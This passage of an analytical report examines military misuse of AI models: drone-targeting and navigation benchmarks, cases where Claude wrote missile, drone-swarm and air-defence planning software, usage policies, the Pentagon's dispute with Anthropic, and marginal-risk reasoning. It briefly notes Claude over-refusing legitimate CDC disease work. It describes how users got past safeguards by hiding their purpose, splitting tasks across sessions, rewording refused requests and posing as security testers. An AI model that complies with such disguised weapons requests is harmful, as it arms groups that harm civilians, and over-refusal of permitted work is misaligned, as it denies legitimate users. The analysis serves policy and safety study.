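| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 76% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 77% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 69% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 53% | almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | under half | almost none |

The strike rate counts all of a model's launches, including the early ones it used to find its mistakes. A model that misses three times, fixes its code and then hits nine times in a row scores 75 percent. Opus 5's 80 percent strike rate against a parked vehicle therefore probably understates how well its final code worked.

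Each strike rate for a single setting comes from only five attempts, each with 12 launches. Launches within an attempt share most of their code and tend to succeed or fail together, so the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on the parked vehicle may be luck. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, is probably too large to be luck.

The parked and moving vehicles in the table had bright colours that stood out from the road. Only Opus 5 ever hit a drab vehicle, on 8 percent of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Armies do all these things, so the models failed in the settings closest to a battlefield. But Anthropic notes that camouflage works better in its simulator than in real life, and that real drones may carry better cameras.

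The second test involved dropping weights from a drone onto a target, as soldiers do with grenades from consumer drones. The drone had to find the target itself, and a flight succeeded if its median miss was within 5 metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Every model did well against a still target. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded almost every time, and even Kimi K3 managed 83 percent. Success rates diverged once the target moved at 3 metres per second, a slow running pace. When the target also weaved and the wind was gusty, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity.

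In the third test, the drone had to reach a series of points while its GPS signal failed or gave false positions. The models had 12 flights to develop their software, which Anthropic then judged on five new flights. With an accurate signal, every model's drone except Sonnet 5's typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5's drone typically stopped 15 to 20 metres away and came within 5 metres on about a third of flights. The Mythos models' drones ended up just under 30 metres away.

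Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by well over 100 metres because their software kept relying on GPS. All the models did poorly when the false GPS position drifted slowly away from the true one, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. Jamming and false signals are common in the war in Ukraine, so the navigation software Kimi K3 wrote unaided would be little use there.

### Drone-Bench

In the strike test, somebody had already marked the target. In Project Pilot, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs studied the separate problem of finding a particular person. The task was to make a small drone find someone in an office from a reference photo and follow them. This is surveillance, and such a drone could also help search for a missing person, but a weapon that hunts an individual would need the same abilities.

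Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark called Drone-Bench, which it runs itself and has not shared with Anthropic. Its five parts require the model to write software that builds a map from video, locates the drone on the map, flies it between rooms, recognises the person, and follows them. Andon's staff, who know AI but are not full-time roboticists, first solved each part with the help of coding agents. Their results became the baseline for 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

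Fable 5 did best and exceeded the baseline on everything except building the map, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon's did. But the software could not fly the drone between rooms, because errors in the map caused errors in later steps, and it once steered the drone into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway.

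These scores come from the best of ten runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five parts, and Anthropic estimates that models' typical performance trails their best by about six months. The best run may matter more for software, because a programmer can have a model try ten times, pick the version that works in the simulator, and copy it to any number of drones. This helps only if the simulator resembles the place where the drones will fly, and Andon tested slow drones in one office with few people.

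An independent benchmark with nearly the same name, *DroneBench*, has four programming tasks that cover most of a drone's control system. Recent models succeed more than half the time. Models do worse when they have to fly the drone themselves. *MissionBench* gave 22 models 120 simulated missions, such as inspecting a structure or patrolling an area, and the best succeeded on fewer than 35 percent. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required format or to end the task.

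The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that models are currently more useful for programming drones than for piloting them. Like the Malian surveillance platform, a drone with finished software keeps working after the model's developer bans the user's account.

### The missile cell in Yemen

The users who came closest to a working weapon were a group in Houthi-controlled northern Yemen, in a case Anthropic labels GTG-87001. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

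Claude did the work of software engineers. It adapted an open-source autopilot, wrote control software and ran simulated flights. The users managed several copies of Claude like a small team, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The users hid the purpose of the software and split the job across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

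The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic does not give the cause, which may have been the software, the motor or something else. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon and reports no flight of either of the larger missiles.

Anthropic does not name the users, but The New York Times says the context clearly points to the Houthis. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that Hazam al-Assad, a member of the movement's political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources and said it had its own production capabilities. Al-Assad has an obvious reason to deny the story, but his claim about existing capabilities is partly true, and it affects the estimate of uplift. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Assessing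 the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* takes account of the help the Houthis have received from Iran and Hezbollah. If the cell was Houthi, it may have had access to people who already knew missiles well.

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), from a research network on extremism and technology, calls this the first publicly known case of its size in which a non-state group used a commercial coding agent instead of engineers to try to make ballistic missiles more accurate and longer-ranged. The evidence supports the first half of this description. On whether the missiles improved, the public record contains only one rocket test, which apparently failed, and no ballistic missile launch.

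### The drone swarm and two Chinese projects

The second case, GTG-27005, was a small team in Russia that set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team said it had money from the Russian defence ministry and two state funds, but Anthropic could not verify this.

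Claude wrote most of the core system, including the software for coordinating the drones, steering them to a target and giving the order to detonate. The team also trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to tell "enemy" from "friendly". A small language model on each drone was to choose between attacking, observing and returning. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

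The team started in mid-May 2026. It ran the software in simulation and loaded part of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that a drone flew with it. If the onboard model worked as badly as the small open models in the drone-control tests, the swarm would have been unreliable, but not necessarily less dangerous, since a drone could mistake a farmer for a soldier and kill him.

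GNET sees the Yemeni and Russian cases as two unrelated groups that used AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, and as a hint of a wider pattern. The shortage is less clear in the Russian case, where the team members already programmed for a living. Claude probably let them take on a project that would otherwise have needed a much larger team.

In GTG-17001, a user in China worked on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the fire control, the part that aims and times the weapon's response. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next one. Claude also wrote parts of the fire control software and a plan for testing them, and used public information to compare the system with American ones.

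Anthropic believes the user worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer and wanted to sell the system to the navy. The project had not yet reached certification or operational testing, and Anthropic reports no prototype. Most of the work was closer to the Russian procurement manager's office work than to the missile programming in Yemen. Claude mainly sped up the work, and a defence manufacturer could have written the proposal without it. The criticism may have made the document more persuasive without making the weapon better, because neither Claude nor the user could test whether the system would stop a torpedo.

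In the fourth case, GTG-17002, a user in China had Claude build software for planning attacks on air defences, which had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could see, estimated how well jamming would work, ranked the targets to suppress first, and assigned jamming flights over several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

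This project seems to have got furthest of the four as software, since it went through so many versions, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used it to plan a real operation. Like the planning tools described earlier, it depends on its data. A suite with the wrong range for a radar will rank the targets wrongly and still display a neat list. The Chinese military presumably has better data on Taiwan's defences than a researcher working with a commercial chatbot, and engineers who could build such a suite. In that case Claude would have saved them time, unless the military had no such software and this was its first draft.

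The user had also connected the suite to a model on an internal network. Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the user from programming with Claude, but the user still had the suite and a model to run with it.

### Materials, factories and test flights

The number of targets that a group hits depends on more than its software:

hits = weapons built × share that fly properly × share of those that hit the target

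Suppose a workshop builds 20 rockets a month, 12 of them fly properly, and one in ten of those hits its target, for an average of 1.2 hits a month. If better guidance raises the hit rate to one in two, the workshop gets 6 hits a month from the same rockets. No software can raise that above 12, and a group that cannot build a rocket motor would get no hits even with better software.

A shortage of materials limits what software can achieve, but it also makes accuracy more valuable. A group supplied by a small workshop can't make up for poor aim by firing more shells, as a well-stocked army can.

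Language models that write software can speed up some weapons projects much more than others. Anyone can buy the parts of a small drone, so software may be most of the remaining work. A ballistic missile also needs large motors and a structure that survives the flight, which are hard to make and mostly under export controls. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the difference. If software is 80 percent of the work on a drone and 20 percent of the work on a missile, a model that wrote it instantly would make the drone project five times faster and the missile project only 1.25 times faster. Both percentages are guesses, but it is fairly safe to assume that software is a larger share of the work on a drone. By this reasoning, the Russian team's plan should worry governments more than the Yemeni group's 2,000 km missile, even though the missile sounds more alarming.

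Yemen is also under a United Nations arms embargo, which Iran has secretly broken to supply the Houthis. Between September 2015 and January 2023, foreign warships intercepted 16 vessels carrying about 29,000 small arms, 2.38 million rounds of ammunition and 365 anti-tank guided missiles (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These seizures show that smuggling is risky, but not how much got through. They also show that the Houthis have partly avoided writing guidance software by importing weapons that already contain it. Claude is therefore most useful to them for weapons that Iran will not or cannot send.

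Testing is the other physical limit. In the simulator, a model's 12 launches were almost free, and each gave useful information. Twelve real launches use up 12 rockets, and each needs a safe range and someone to recover the data. Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace hardware tests for a weapon that has to work on a battlefield. The Yemeni group's experience fits this, since its rocket failed after a great deal of work in simulation. But the model also helped after the failure, when the group would otherwise have needed an experienced engineer to read the data. Cheap drones weaken this limit too, because a team can afford to crash dozens of them.

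Anthropic says the users in all four cases already had access to the weapons hardware and firmware, and expertise in it. The cases are therefore evidence that people who understand a weapon can use a model in place of programmers, but not that a beginner could build one. In its study of the drone tests, however, the company expects models to give groups with few resources expertise that they never had. The four cases can't settle whether models do this, because beginners may have tried and failed without appearing in a list of the most notable cases. To test it, a trial would have to give novices real drones and compare those who use a model with those who have only the internet.

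Anthropic argues that the drone results are "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet, no ready-made solutions, and no person to study the flight data, all of which a motivated group would have. Much of what held the weaker models back was the kind of mistake a human partner could correct. This is a good argument about what the models can program, and the four cases support it because their users were partners of this kind. The newest models are probably also better than those tested.

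The simulator results are weaker evidence about weapons, because the simulated camera showed a simpler scene than a real one would. Code that hits a parked car in the simulator may miss outdoors. Anthropic points out that some drones in service have a dedicated module that tracks the target, which would remove the main cause of failure in the harder settings. That supports treating the results as a lower bound, but it also reduces the model's marginal value, because a group that can buy the module doesn't need a model to write the hardest part.

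Open-weight models also trail further behind in writing weapons software than in locating people. In the text test, Kimi K3 came within about 6 km of Anthropic's best model at locating people. But its software hit the parked vehicle about one-fifth as often as Opus 5's, and was useless once GPS became unreliable. For now, a company that refuses to write weapons software therefore denies its users more than one that refuses to locate people from their posts. How long this will last is uncertain. If open-weight models trail the best ones in this field by the four to six months that the NCSC estimates for cyber operations, refusal delays users by only months. The delay may already be shorter for an engineer who can correct Kimi K3's mistakes. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could switch to another model and keep most of its work.

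## What the usage policies forbid and how they are enforced

Anthropic banned weapons work long before the group in Yemen asked Claude for guidance software. Companies set out such bans in a usage policy, which every customer accepts as part of the contract. The policy gives a company grounds to refuse a request or close an account, but the company can enforce it only if it can see what customers are doing.

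### Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company terms. The weapons section prohibits customers from designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons. It also covers software for operating them, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and any work to arm a drone. The ban applies even to lawful manufacturers, so a licensed missile company may not design missiles with the commercial version of Claude. It may still use Claude for payroll, because Anthropic does not exclude entire industries.

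The surveillance section covers more military work. Customers may not track people without their consent by their location, movements, communications or associations, whether live or from data collected earlier. Anthropic gives facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. Customers also may not build tools for such surveillance, or identify pseudonymous people in order to surveil or harm them.

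Anthropic does not define "battlefield management". The term is listed under tracking people, so it presumably covers software that follows enemy soldiers across a map, and perhaps not a program that plans ammunition deliveries. An officer could not tell from the policy how Anthropic would treat a planning tool that does both.

Customers may carry out cyber operations only if the network's owner has agreed, as when they search for flaws in a client's network. Anthropic added a section on hacking to its usage policy in September 2025 (*Usage Policy Update*, 2025).

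Several of the cases described earlier fall under rules that do not mention weapons. The surveillance section covers both the Chinese office that compiled dossiers on clergy and the consultant who built Mali's phone-monitoring platform. The Moscow procurement manager's case is harder to classify, because the clause on export controls concerns weapons. The general clause on breaking the law refers to laws "in your jurisdiction", which for a buyer in Moscow would not obviously include European trade controls. The manager's clearest violation was using Claude from Russia, where Anthropic does not offer it.

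### Five companies compared

| Company and version | Weapons | Surveillance | Cyber operations | Military and government use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans design, production, testing and software for operating them | Bans tracking people without consent and building tools for it | Bans intrusion without the owner's permission | No general ban; contracts can loosen the rules for selected governments |
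| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans development, procurement and use, including conventional weapons | Bans face databases without consent, social scoring and live biometric identification by police | Bans malicious cyber activity | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Google, December 2024 | No separate clause; bans help with violent extremism and illegal goods | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans malware and phishing | No separate clause |
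| xAI, 2025 | Names only chemical and biological weapons and weapons of mass destruction | General duty to respect privacy | General ban on illegal or harmful use | No separate clause |
| Meta's Llama models, 2025 | Bans illegal weapons and weapons development | Bans collecting sensitive personal data without the legal right to do so | Bans malicious code | Bans military use and espionage, with an exception for the US government and its contractors |

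Companies revise these terms often, and the four besides Anthropic may have changed theirs since the versions shown.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all restrict surveillance and hacking whether or not a weapon is involved, so calling their policies bans on weapons is inaccurate. xAI has the thinnest rules and covers conventional weapons only through a general ban on seriously harming people.

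### From public rules to private contracts

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept its ban on weapons. Defence ministries could then use its models for work such as cyber defence or paperwork. That November, Meta made an exception to its policy for American agencies and defence contractors. In February 2025, Google deleted a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven.

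Anthropic loosened its rules through contracts. An earlier version of its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected government customers might do, but kept the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

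A company's public policy is therefore a poor guide to what an armed force may do with its model. The terms that matter are in contracts that outsiders rarely see. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), an article on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### The "all lawful uses" clause

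In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about bringing Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

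A company that accepts the clause leaves the law as the only limit, and the law permits a lot on the two points Anthropic cared about. No US statute bans a weapon that chooses its own targets. A Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of some autonomous weapons, but the department can revise its own directive. Surveillance law protects the content of Americans' phone calls much better than the location records that data brokers sell, which federal agencies have bought without a warrant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the negotiations that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws.

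The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander who must consult a supplier's terms may act too late. But it only justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

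Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, had the more practical worry that getting exceptions to the limits would take too long during a missile attack. He said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed one. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

Michael also pointed to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the raid. Michael wrote that this created doubt about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Before the department took any action,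 Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

By September, Michael was also saying that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but not to exclude Anthropic.

### The two red lines

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks and kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove these technical objections, but Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, an objection that does not depend on reliability.

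Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

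Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so Claude was still in use when the war with Iran began the following day.

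On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in the memorandum that justified the formal designation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. One of them, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

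Much of Lin's reasoning rests on how little evidence the government produced. Its whole case was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael had warned that Anthropic could use hidden access to disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Justice Department lawyers had argued at a July hearing that such models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware, as Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026). If so, the same worry applies to the models that replaced Claude.

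The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

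Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law requires an intent to deceive. In her view, a company that openly enforces its contract terms does not meet that test.

Henderson makes the stronger argument about consequences, because the majority's reasoning could apply to any AI developer. All of them train each new version of their models, and any of them could train it to refuse some military requests. Anthropic stood out because it had announced its limits and would not withdraw them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, raised a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision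 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but it lost the wider bans on federal agencies and on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Both cases could take years to finish. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

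The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, since full-court rehearings are rare.

### The replacement of Claude

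In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reports that on 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and expected to finish by the end of the month. The Maven work had moved first. Even with the president's order, the Pentagon therefore needed a little over six months to change models and slightly overran its own deadline. In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the change was complete, which fits this schedule.

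OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it forbids using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. These limits resemble the ones over which Anthropic had just lost its contract. The Pentagon had ruled in January that it would accept only "any lawful use" wording, so OpenAI's limits must either repeat what the law already forbids or depend on something other than the contract.

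OpenAI emphasised other means of control. It runs its models only in the cloud, controls its own safety software and involves employees with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language", because a model in the cloud cannot be built into a weapon.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked to the press. He is a competitor, but Mulligan's argument does have a gap. Running the model in the cloud keeps it off a drone that has lost its radio link, but any connected program can still send the cloud a picture and pass the model's answer to an armed drone. The safety software could matter more. If OpenAI's staff can see what it flags and act on it, the company has more control on classified networks than Anthropic had. OpenAI has not published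 any instance of its safeguards blocking a military request.

### How a company stops a prohibited use

A company has several chances to stop a user on its own service, beginning with a regional block. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it forbids customers to resell or pass on access. A service can check where a connection or payment seems to come from, but users can hide their location with a foreign server, a foreign card or a reseller, and users in all three countries got past the block.

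Safety classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those that look prohibited. Anthropic runs them in selected fields, including hacking and biology, and lets vetted professionals apply for looser settings. It warns that a block does not prove a violation, since a security tester hired by a bank may send the same request as a thief.

The model may also refuse by itself, because its developer has trained it to. Refusals work well against a single blatant request and badly against persistence. Suppose a model refuses a certain request nine times in ten, and each rewording counts as a fresh attempt. The chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is

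1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Real attempts are not independent, so 88 percent is too neat. But rewording did work for the user linked to the Chinese cyber police.

Because of such users, companies also examine accounts over time. An investigator who reads weeks of requests can recognize a missile project from what a classifier would label only as programming questions. Investigators can also link accounts, as Anthropic did with those of the two Iranian units. The company may then warn the customer, slow down the service or ban the account, and it shares some findings with governments and other firms.

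Investigations take time, and the user can keep working until the investigation ends. Anthropic says that in one extortion case, criminals stole an AI access key from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Misuse of a stolen key is especially hard to catch because the account belongs to an honest customer.

Contract terms are useful only against customers with something to lose. A defence contractor that breaks them risks a lawsuit and the loss of a supplier, while the missile developers in Yemen risked only losing an account.

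### What a company can see

| Where the model runs | Can the developer read requests? | Can it block them? | Can it cut off the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classified network (Claude Gov) | No | Only through habits trained in beforehand | Only by ending supply or withholding new versions |
| Open-weight model on the user's computer | No | Only through trained habits, which the user can remove | No |

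The middle row comes from Anthropic's evidence in the California case. A monitoring program on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's requests, or change or shut down a model it has delivered. To alter the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. Anthropic had a strong motive to present itself as powerless, since the Pentagon accused it of planning sabotage. But the government had the systems and did not contradict these claims, so they are probably right.

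The evidence that cleared Anthropic of the sabotage charge also shows that the company could not enforce its two red lines, which the court described as "a purely contractual limit". If an intelligence agency had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

Training can still make a delivered model refuse requests, but it is imprecise. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests related to legitimate work on dangerous diseases at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to get the model to answer.

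Developers of open-weight models can restrict their use only through a licence. Users can run the models offline and, with modest additional training, remove most refusals. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said its licence forbade this, but the company could not switch the tool off.

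### Where safeguards held and where they failed

Anthropic reports that only one case of the misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that in this case someone illicitly trained another model on Claude's answers. It says extra safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do in harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may partly explain the result, but access was also narrower. Anthropic first released Mythos to selected partners for defensive work, so few criminals could have tried it. The company can also count only the misuse it detects.

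The smaller models' safeguards worked best when users were open about what they wanted, and failed mostly when users hid the purpose, divided the job into ordinary programming tasks or claimed to be testing a client's defences.

In Mali and Yemen, Anthropic banned the accounts too late to undo the work. It reports the operations it disrupted, but not how many prohibited requests Claude answered or how long the banned accounts had been active before anyone noticed. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how often its safeguards fail.

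## Whether a line at weapons falls where the added harm is

Every rule in a usage policy takes effort to enforce and turns away some honest customers, so it matters which uses the rules prohibit. The simplest rule draws the line at weapons. Customers may not design, build or modify a weapon, or write software that operates one, but may do anything else. The large companies' public policies prohibit more than this, but people arguing about military AI keep returning to weapons, and one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up concerned them. A line at weapons is in the right place if it prohibits the uses where a model adds the most harm. Checking this requires a way to compare added harm across very different uses.

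### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual method for measuring added harm. It proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what closed models or older technology already make possible. The proposal was meant to settle a recurring argument about open-weight models, in which one side showed that a model could explain something dangerous and the other replied that a search engine could too.

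The unmasking of anonymous accounts can illustrate their six-step method. The analyst first names the threat, here a security service that wants the names of its online critics. The second step is to assess the existing risk. Investigators can already unmask a few people by hand, but the older software that Lermen and colleagues tested hardly worked. The third is to list existing defences, which are mostly the cost of that labour, plus privacy law where courts enforce it. The fourth is to look for evidence of added risk, and in the same tests language models found hundreds of times as many true matches as the older software. The fifth is to consider how easily defenders could respond. Websites can limit bulk copying, but nobody can take back posts that a security service has already copied. The last is to record the assumptions, chiefly that frightened dissidents are as easy to find as the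 forum users in the test, who had little to hide. Dissidents are probably harder to find, so the added risk is large but smaller than the test suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because the older tools took skill and the defences were weak.

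The first of these judgments is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Since then, a model has taken over the British government's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and open-weight models trail the best ones by only months. The method still worked, because the doubtful assumption had been written down in the sixth step.

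Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of. The first limitation matters for usage policies because a rule that prevents a little harm may also block a lot of useful work.

### Compared with what?

Critics of marginal risk mostly object to the comparison it relies on. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available.

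The added harm can depend heavily on what a model is compared with. In locating people from the text of their tweets, Anthropic's best model had a median error roughly 370 km lower than the best earlier method, though the tests differed somewhat. Its error was about 6 km lower than that of Kimi K3, which anyone can download. The 370 km difference measures how much language models have reduced people's privacy, while the 6 km difference measures how much privacy people would regain if Anthropic alone withdrew its model.

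A post-AI baseline also rises with each new model. Suppose each model lets a security service unmask 5 percent more people than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten models the service unmasks 63 percent more people than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says companies or regulators should set a tolerable level of risk before measuring how much anyone adds to it. Companies have not agreed on a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, and others with their own last model or a competitor's.

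The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that moving baselines can let risk creep upwards. It also argues in their favour that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage is real, but moving baselines can protect the company from it only by exposing other people to more risk.

Percentages can mislead too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. The Iranian unit that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year would profile about 320 more with a 5 percent gain, while a workshop that fires three rockets a year could double its accuracy and hit only one more target.

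### Five tests

A prohibition does the most good when it meets five tests.

1. The model adds a lot to what the user could do without any language model.
2. The harm is severe, and nobody can undo it.
3. The company can detect violations.
4. A user who loses the model cannot easily switch to another.
5. No law or chain of command already keeps the use in check.

The first two tests measure how much harm is at stake, and the other three how much of it a company's rule can prevent. One can write this as a product:

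harm prevented = harm the model adds × share the company catches × share of caught users who cannot switch × share that law or command would not have stopped

Suppose that unmasking people adds 100 units of harm and writing weapons software adds 20. The company catches 30 percent of the unmasking and 50 percent of the weapons work. Among the users it catches, 10 percent of those unmasking people have no good substitute for the model, compared with 60 percent of those writing weapons software. In both cases, the law would have stopped a tenth of the harm anyway. A rule against unmasking people then prevents 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 units of harm, and a rule against writing weapons software prevents 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

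These numbers are invented, but they show that a line at weapons could be the more effective rule even if most of the added harm lay elsewhere. Whether it actually is more effective depends mainly on how easily users can switch.

The table applies the tests to the seven uses. The ratings are judgments from the evidence on each use.

| Use | What the model adds | Severity and reversibility | Detection | Switching | Law or command |
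|---|---|---|---|---|---|
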